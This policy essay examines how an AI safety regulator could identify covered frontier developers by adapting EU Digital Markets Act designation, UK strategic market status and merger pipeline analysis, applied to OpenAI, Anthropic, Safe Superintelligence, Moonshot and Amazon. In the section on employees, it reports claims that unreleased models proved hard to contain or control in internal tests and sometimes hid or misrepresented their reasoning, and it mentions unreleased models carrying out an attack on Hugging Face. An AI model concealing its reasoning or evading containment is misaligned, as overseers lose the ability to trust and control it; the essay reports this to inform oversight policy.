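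The Commission designated Meta's Marketplace, where Facebook users buy and sell goods, in September 2023 using data from the previous three years, and it stayed on the list for 19 months. But on July 31, five weeks before the decision, Meta had limited how many listings each user could publish, which removed the criterion the Commission used to identify business users. The General Court of the European Union announced on June 3, 2026, that it had annulled this part of the designation because the Commission had not taken the change into account or properly explained its effect (*Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Meta's Messenger stayed on the list.

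Harneys' *EU Court partially annuls Meta's "gatekeeper" designations under the Digital Markets Act* (2026) calls this the first successful challenge to a gatekeeper designation. The ruling made little difference because the Commission, after its own review, had withdrawn Marketplace from the list 14 months earlier. Agence Europe's *European Commission expects "limited" impact following cancellation of Meta's designation* (2026) reports that the withdrawal came in April 2025, when Marketplace no longer had enough business users. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake as the Commission. Inflection lost almost its whole team when Microsoft hired its staff. If that happened to a lab a month before designation, data from the last three years would describe a lab that no longer existed.

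### Services below the numbers

Apple's iPadOS narrowly missed the threshold for end users. The Commission opened an investigation on the day of the first designations and added iPadOS to the list on April 29, 2024. It found that iPadOS had eleven times the threshold number of business users and that its number of end users would probably rise. It also found that consumers were reluctant to leave Apple's other products and services, and that iPad owners were too important for app developers to ignore. This was a fairly easy case because iPadOS was close to the end-user threshold and Apple was already on the list.

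Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, which rent computing power to other companies, were harder cases. A threshold of 45 million monthly end users suits a social network better than a service that runs behind other companies' websites. The Commission opened investigations into both on November 18, 2025, and announced its provisional conclusions in June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) says that the two had apparently far outpaced their competitors in capacity and investment, and that customers seemed to face high costs if they switched. It adds that AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" in how businesses chose a cloud provider.

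Much of this evidence was the kind merger authorities use. The Commission questioned cloud customers, rival providers and independent software companies, and the Dutch competition authority supplied staff for a joint team. Amazon and Microsoft were already gatekeepers for other services. The Commission took this as proof that they had a significant impact on the EU market, so it had one fewer requirement to investigate in depth.

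On December 8, 2026, the European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* says they had led the market for nearly two decades. The companies have until June 2027 to comply, almost 19 months after the investigations began. A separate investigation into whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services is still running.

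The dispute will probably continue in court. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon said it would challenge the decision and that Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google Cloud. Microsoft's complaint is predictable, but any authority that names the top two companies in a market has to explain why it did not name the third.

### Britain's slower route

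The UK has a similar status, but meeting its turnover threshold does not create a presumption that a company qualifies. Under a law that took effect in January 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" for a particular digital activity. To be eligible, the company must have more than £25 billion in worldwide turnover or more than £1 billion in UK turnover. The CMA must then look at least five years ahead and find that the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The CMA has nine months to decide and can extend this by up to three months. A designation lasts five years.

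The CMA opened its investigation of Google's search business on January 14, 2025, and designated it on October 10. Google handled more than 90 percent of UK searches. The CMA's investigation of Apple's and Google's mobile platforms ran from January 23 to October 22. Practically every smartphone in the UK used one of the two platforms, and the CMA found that people rarely switched between them.

These were about the clearest cases the CMA could have chosen, and each took almost the full nine months. Designation also imposes few duties, because the CMA must then write conduct rules for each company and consult on them. It can fit those rules to the company, whereas the DMA applies mostly the same list to every designated company. But an authority that has to prove every case from scratch will spend much of its time on companies whose importance is obvious.

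The CMA had difficulty with AI even in the search case. It included Google's AI-written search summaries but left out the Gemini assistant, which it promised to keep under review because the market was uncertain. If a five-year forecast was too difficult for one AI product, it would be even harder for frontier AI as a whole.

### What a safety law could copy

The DMA's procedure would suit AI safety law well. Companies report themselves when they meet a numerical threshold, and the authority lists the obvious cases within about two months and saves its investigators' time for disputed ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably be on such a list with little argument. A gatekeeper also stays on the list when it updates its product, whereas the AI Act classifies each model separately.

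The financial threshold would also improve on the American ones. The DMA accepts either turnover or market value, and it allows the market value of private companies to be estimated. A market-value test could cover Safe Superintelligence, which revenue tests miss, based on what investors paid for the company's shares. The figure would need to be well below €75 billion to cover smaller labs. Some overvalued companies would meet it, but they could rebut the presumption.

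User numbers don't work for identifying frontier AI developers, because they miss both internal use and downloaded copies of open-weight models. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, a sister law to the DMA, in a category for services that at least a tenth of the EU's population use each month (Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*). A user threshold is reasonable for harms that grow with the audience, such as misleading answers to ordinary questions, but it doesn't cover a stronger model that OpenAI has not released.

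A safety law should not reuse the gatekeeper list. The list includes the travel company Booking, and it includes Amazon because of its online store and cloud, regardless of how good Amazon's AI models are.

The DMA's timetable is the hardest part to adapt. If a chatbot launched in January 2027 and passed both user thresholds that year and in the next two, its owner would first meet all the conditions at the end of 2029. The owner would notify the Commission by the end of February 2030, the Commission would designate it by early May, and the duties would apply in early November, almost four years after launch. The three-year requirement makes sense for a law about entrenched positions, but it is too slow for safety regulation because a model can be dangerous in its first week.

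An investigation below the thresholds is faster but still slow by AI standards. At the pace Epoch AI estimated, the best score on its index would have risen by almost 15 points while the Commission investigated AWS and Azure. That is three times the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the model that broke its record. By the time the Commission reached a decision, the evidence about a lab's position would be several releases old. The Marketplace judgment suggests that a court might annul a designation that ignored what had happened since.

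The DMA imposes no obligations while the Commission considers a serious rebuttal, and then gives a gatekeeper six months to comply because it may have to redesign its products. A safety law could avoid much of this delay by imposing light duties first, as the Grail case suggested. Registration and incident reporting could start as soon as a developer crosses a threshold or the regulator opens an investigation.

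Lawsuits would be less of an obstacle than their length suggests, provided that designations stay in force during them. ByteDance, for example, had to comply with the DMA throughout its challenge. But companies listed by mistake could wait two or three years for a judgment, so they would need a quick way to ask the regulator to reconsider.

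## Applying pipeline mapping to AI developers in late 2026

No law, agency or paper appears to propose using competition authorities' methods to decide which AI developers a safety law should cover. The closest work either studies competition in AI for its own sake or bases safety rules on fixed numerical thresholds.

*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) aims to protect innovation by keeping large companies from using their market power to hold back newcomers. It identifies four chokepoints: computing resources, data, access to models, and distribution of products. A safety regulator would look at most of the same resources for a different reason, which is that a developer without chips or data cannot build a dangerous model.

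For safety regulation, Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than models but select them by spending alone. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover a developer that has begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The plan has no revenue test, so a lab without sales could qualify. Its duties extend to models that a company uses only internally. The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually adopt a measure of capability. Until then, the plan would miss efficient developers for the same reason California's law does.

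A regulator could adapt the European Commission's steps in Dow/DuPont fairly directly. It would define the field of research, divide the work into stages, collect evidence from several sources, and place each developer in those stages.

### Defining the race by danger

A safety regulator should define innovation spaces by dangerous abilities, whereas the Commission defined them by the crops and pests researchers worked on. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists cyberattack, biological weapons, and automated AI research (AI that builds better AI) as the three that the main frontier companies track. ARI's list adds large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The shorter list is a reasonable start because companies already test for those abilities.

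A developer would count as competing on cyber capability if it were working on a model that could plausibly reach a stated level of skill, whatever it planned to sell. A public body would have to set a common test for that level, because the regulator could not take it from the companies' own frameworks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that the companies' thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, so two companies can claim similar commitments while releasing models with very different levels of risk.

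It could then measure a developer's distance from the lead in time:

lag = date the developer's model reaches a level − date a leader's model first reached it

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Mythos 5 did about equally well on three new ranges. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four or five months. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months for the best open-weight models, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

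Measuring a developer's lag in months works for both meanings of "frontier". A law about emerging abilities can cover every developer within, say, a year of the leader, while a law about a fixed danger can cover any developer that has reached the level of Mythos 5, even after the leaders have surpassed that level.

The regulator would need a separate measurement for each danger, because a developer can match the leaders at one kind of work and be far behind at another. In benchmark results that Amazon (2026) published with its Ergo model, K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. But on FrontierML, a machine-learning test that is closer to automated AI research than DeepSWE is, K3.1 Pro scored 29.6 and Opus 5.5 scored 57.5.

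### Six stages and who can see them

AI development has recognizable steps, even though regulators do not impose a sequence of stages on AI developers as they do on drug and pesticide companies.

| Stage | Signs that a developer has reached it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity secured | Chip orders, cloud contracts, electricity agreements | Chip makers, cloud companies, investors |
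| Experiments | Many small training runs, growing research staff | The developer and its cloud provider |
| Main training run | Thousands of chips working on one job for weeks | The developer and its cloud provider |
| Further training | Reinforcement learning, or training on another model's outputs | The developer, and sometimes the other model's owner |
| Internal use | Employees and automated agents working with an unreleased model | Staff and evaluators with inside access |
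| Release | Customers can use the model or download its weights | Everyone |

Developers can repeat or skip steps. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro came out 99 days after Kimi K3. Moonshot kept the model at 2.8 trillion parameters and did no new main training run. It put much more computing power into further training, especially reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, and the model's score on one combined index rose from about 44 to about 55. A regulator that watched only for main training runs would have missed this improvement. Brundage and colleagues give the compute used in the main run as their example of an early regulatory measure that went wrong.

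The map should also record which developers train their models on the outputs of other developers' models. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If Moonshot's next model is much stronger, labs that train on its outputs may improve their own models soon afterwards without buying many more chips.

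### Evidence from suppliers, documents and people

Chip makers and cloud companies are the best place to start, because a developer cannot train a large model without them. An H100 chip running at 40 percent of its rated speed needs this many hours to perform 10^26 operations:

10^26 / (2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 35 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that would cost about $70 million, so a single run of this size would not reach ARI's $100 million spending threshold. A developer that divided the work evenly among four cloud companies would use fewer than 9 million chip-hours at each. No supplier would see a run large enough to matter, so the regulator would have to add up reports from all four. The total would still include chip-hours used to answer customers' questions, so a high total should lead the regulator to investigate rather than to cover the developer automatically.

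Supplier records might even reveal something about foreign labs. *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reports that the US government is investigating whether Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia GB300 chips outside China. If it did, a data center outside Chinese jurisdiction may have records of the training run.

The regulator would want the developer's research budgets, a list of its past and planned training runs, internal test results, and presentations to investors. Accounts alone would arrive too late, because companies spend the money several months before they release a model. Epoch AI allowed for this delay when it compared companies' research computing with their final training runs, matching each period's spending with models released one quarter later. A regulator that received spending figures at the end of each quarter could therefore learn of a model only as it was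 released.

Customers can show that a developer matters before an official test does. Fortune reported in July that the coding company Cursor had used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gave Kimi K2.6 "lower-level work". A regulator that asked these companies would have learned that American companies took Moonshot seriously, and that at least one of them did not use its model for the hardest jobs.

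Employees know most about unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources also said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it.

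Anonymous accounts can't establish how large the companies' internal lead is, and worried employees may be more willing to talk. But two public events support the claim that the lead exists. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and unreleased OpenAI models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

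Mills also reports a debate about whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently. Doing so would weaken any coverage test that begins with a release, including the one in Senator Warner's bill. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good argument for covering developers once they use a model internally.

### Evaluators with inside access

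Outside evaluators have begun working inside the two companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

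Such evaluators could determine how advanced the best internal models are, which no outside test can do. If those models are four months ahead of the public ones, Moonshot's lag is eight or nine months rather than four or five. METR works at both companies, so it may be able to compare their unreleased models, if its agreements allow it to use what it learns at one company in its work on the other.

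The evaluators are poorly placed to help a regulator decide who is covered, though, because they work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which are clearly frontier developers. A regulator would learn more from one evaluator at Safe Superintelligence than from a fifth evaluator at OpenAI. An evaluator whose agreed scope is to study whether a model deceives its users may never see next year's training plans. A company is also most likely to redact the facts that a coverage test needs, such as the size of a training run or an unreleased model's scores. And because the arrangements are voluntary, a company can decline to renew one.

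A law could fix much of this by giving the regulator an unredacted copy of each report and the power to place evaluators at developers that have not invited any. ARI proposes a permanent government team modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Covered developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has taken over their research, and report material changes within four business days. These proposals apply only to developers the law already covers, so the regulator would need at least some of the same powers over borderline cases.

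### Placing the developers

**OpenAI and Anthropic** have reached every stage, and their models define the lead. The regulator could cover them without a long investigation. It would mainly need to learn how far their internal models had advanced, since every other developer's distance behind the lead depends on it.

**Safe Superintelligence** has clearly reached the first stage, given its funding and its deal with Nvidia. An August report that its first product might be close suggests it has trained at least one substantial model, but nothing public shows how large or how good that model is. The regulator could require the lab to register immediately and list its training runs. Heavier duties would follow if the list showed a run comparable to those of the leaders, or if internal tests found a dangerous ability.

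**Moonshot AI** has released its strongest model, Kimi K3, so outsiders can measure it directly. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American evaluation from July, which included ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026), K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

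By the autumn, K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. The tests were different, so the results do not show exactly how much Moonshot improved. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Even if it did, the model may still be dangerous, because general skill at coding and planning also helps a model break into networks. Huxiu reports that Moonshot plans to make its next flagship larger, so the regulator would expect Moonshot to remain competitive.

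**Amazon** released Ergo on December 1, 2026. On Amazon's own coding test, which used tasks kept out of training, Ergo scored 65.4 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 percent, and OpenAI's previous-generation GPT-5.5 scored 55.3 percent. Ergo therefore falls between two generations of the leaders' models on this test, but the gap differs on others. Ergo beat Opus 5.5 by 74.2 to 71.3 on DeepSWE and lost by 21.3 to 61.2 on Terminal-Bench Science. Amazon chose the benchmarks and ran most of the Ergo tests itself.

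None of the twelve benchmarks in Amazon's comparison measures skill at cyberattack or help with biological weapons. Amazon can run such tests. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports Amazon researchers' evaluation of an earlier model under the company's own safety rules. The regulator should test Ergo independently, because Amazon has released the weights and cannot recall them. Amazon still trails the leaders, but its latest model raises the same concern as Moonshot's.

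### How the tests compare

The table applies each test separately to these five developers, with OpenAI and Anthropic in one row. The compute threshold is 10^26 operations, the revenue threshold is $500 million in the previous calendar year, and the spending threshold is $1 billion on AI over 36 months. A developer meets the capability test if public evidence shows a dangerous ability at about the level of Mythos 5. The pipeline assessment assumes that the regulator can demand documents.

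| Developer | Compute | Revenue | Spending | Capability | Pipeline assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic (established leaders) | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Safe Superintelligence (lab without revenue) | Unclear | Missed | Unclear | Missed | Caught |
| Moonshot AI (low-cost follower) | Unclear | Missed | Unclear | Caught | Caught |
| Amazon (large trailing company) | Unclear | Caught | Caught | Unclear | Caught |

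Amazon's result on compute may be surprising. EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights* (2026) reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. By the standard formula, its main training run would reach 10^26 operations only with

10^26 / (6 × 5.5 × 10^10) ≈ 3 × 10^14 tokens

or 300 trillion. That is far more data than in the earlier examples, so Ergo may well fall below California's threshold unless Amazon used a great deal of compute in further training. It would cross the EU's threshold at 30 trillion tokens. Amazon could also have trained a larger model that it has not released.

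Moonshot's 2026 revenue will probably exceed $500 million, so a test based on the previous year's revenue would start to cover it in January 2027, two months after it released the weights of K3.1 Pro. Huxiu cites a Bloomberg report that the company's annualized revenue, its current rate of sales projected over a year, rose from $300 million in June 2026 to more than $1 billion by August. At $1 billion a year, Moonshot would take in about $333 million in the last four months of 2026 alone.

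The column for pipeline assessment looks better than it should because an assessment that can use every kind of evidence will naturally catch more developers than a test that uses only one. Without documents, Safe Superintelligence would move to "unclear". Moonshot counts as caught because the regulator can tell that it belongs on the list, whether or not the regulator can make it comply.

To be useful, the assessment must also exclude companies that don't belong on the list, and it does this fairly well. Airbnb would stay off the list because it adapts other companies' models and has no evident plans for a frontier training run. A lab that had lost almost its whole team, as Inflection did, would come off the list once the regulator had checked that its remaining models were secure and not dangerous.

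### A strong competitor may be harmless

Evidence from customers and rivals can direct attention to the wrong developer. Amazon reports that Ergo takes an average of 14.3 minutes and $1.41 to complete one of its coding tasks, while K3.1 Pro takes 21.7 minutes and $1.58. That difference would matter a lot to a buyer, but it does not show whether either model could help someone attack a hospital's computers.

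The best remedy is to cover a developer if there is evidence of any one serious danger. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for audits, with one threshold for general capability and others for particular risks. Separate thresholds would also cover a specialized biology model that a map of general-purpose developers would leave out.

### What developers and rivals leave out

Developers publish information that helps them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises advances in coding, 3D modeling and financial research. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* records that Amazon does not disclose which public datasets it used to train its flagship model, or the name of the web crawler that collected data for the model. Patents would reveal little about either company's next model.

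A company may also withhold its best inventions for years. According to Corrigan, AT&T invented the answering machine, the fiber-optic cable and the speakerphone but did not release them because it feared they would undermine its business. The public learned this through an antitrust settlement in 1956. A list of AT&T's products would have badly understated what its laboratory could do.

For AI, the remedy is a confidential report that every serious developer files in the same format. It would list each training run above a set size and the developer's best internal score on each test for dangerous capabilities, including scores for models it never plans to sell. ARI's quarterly reports could be a starting point, although they are mainly about automated research.

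Rivals and governments have interests of their own, as the Inflection case showed. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of using large-scale distillation to copy Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers responded that the accusation lacked evidence, and some emphasized Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

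Whether Moonshot depends on copying American models matters for the map. If it does, it may fall behind when American companies restrict access, but if its progress comes mostly from its own research, it could catch up. A regulator should ask Anthropic for records of who queried Fable 5, how often and for what, rather than for an opinion of its competitor. Until someone produces such records, the accusation is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish anything about Moonshot's abilities.

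### Why a developer would cooperate

An AI developer facing new duties, unlike a merging company waiting for clearance, gains by delaying, interpreting questions narrowly, or writing less down. This is the method's most serious weakness, because much of the evidence in Dow/DuPont and Grail came from internal documents.

A safety regulator could not use the files from merger cases either. Fridman (2026) writes that Microsoft paid $650 million and hired nearly all of Inflection's 70 employees without filing a merger notice, and that Amazon, Google and Meta then used similar arrangements to absorb start-ups. Tech Policy Press points out that merger reviews generally start only when a buyer gains control, while much of the influence in frontier AI comes from stakes and contracts that don't give control.

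Fines for failing to comply with the regulator's demands for documents would therefore have to be large enough to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If a developer refuses to answer, the law should also let the regulator decide from the available evidence that the developer is covered, as the DMA does. The regulator could check developers' replies against cloud records and information from protected whistleblowers. To catch a lab that moves from one company to another, the regulator could require notice when a large part of a research team leaves together.

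Developers might cooperate more willingly if coverage benefited them. Under ARI's plan, a company that complied with the federal rules would automatically satisfy equivalent or weaker state requirements. For a developer that already operates in California, New York and Illinois, that could be worth more than staying off the list.

### Slow investigations and fast releases

The Dow/DuPont investigation took nine months, almost three times as long as the gap between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. A regulator that had ended its investigation in July because K3 was far behind at cyberattacks would have missed the stronger K3.1 Pro.

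The regulator should therefore keep the map up to date instead of opening a new case each time. Developers and cloud companies would update their information every quarter, and the regulator would review a developer sooner if it placed a large new chip order, its models scored higher on tests for dangerous capabilities, or a well-known research team joined it. Together with light early duties and a presumption like the one in the EU's Digital Markets Act, this would remove most of the delay.

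Even this would sometimes be too slow, because a developer can release weights the day after it finishes a model, before any quarterly report is due. The regulator could require a short notice before release, but that would only help with developers it already knew about.

### Foreign and secret projects

An American regulator can fine Amazon, but it has little power over a Beijing lab such as Moonshot if the lab ignores its questions. It could still test any model that Moonshot released, ask American customers how they used it, and collect chip records from data centers in friendly countries. It could also place duties on American companies that host or substantially modify a dangerous model, but it couldn't reach people who download the weights and run them privately. Cooperation between testing bodies, like the joint evaluation of Kimi K3, would at least save each country from discovering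 the same danger separately.

For models that no regulator can control, the lag is useful. AISI argues that it gives advance notice of when advanced abilities will be available without the protections that closed developers can apply. If a leader's model first reached a dangerous level in January and the lag stayed at four to seven months, defenders could expect an open-weight equivalent between May and August and could repair vulnerable systems before then. But if the leader had kept its model secret, nobody outside would know that the lag period had started, which is another reason to require reports on internal models.

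A secret domestic project would be easier to find because it needs chips, electricity and people. But a government's own classified project might be exempt from the law, and a small team that used distillation might need too little compute for suppliers to notice. Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers is probably the best available way to find such a team, though it would be much less reliable than a cloud provider's records.

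### Discretion, lobbying and lawsuits

A regulator that can use more kinds of evidence has more freedom to reach the answer it wants. ARI complains that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A pipeline assessment could become equally arbitrary if officials decided privately which evidence mattered. Leading developers would lobby to have their rivals classed as frontier developers, and companies with political influence would lobby to be left out.

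Congress could limit this discretion by listing the dangers and the permitted kinds of evidence in the statute. The regulator would publish the passing scores for its danger tests and its method of measuring lag before it assessed any developer. It would also disclose its meetings with developers and give reasons for each decision, leaving out trade secrets. Reconsidering decisions quickly and letting outsiders challenge exemptions would correct some of its mistakes.

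Some lawsuits would follow anyway, and the regulator's evidence would affect its chances of winning. If it covered Amazon because Ergo was good at writing software, Amazon could reasonably reply that customers want the product to do that. The regulator would have a much stronger case if it had first tested Ergo on the same cyber ranges as Kimi K3.1 Pro and found a similar ability.
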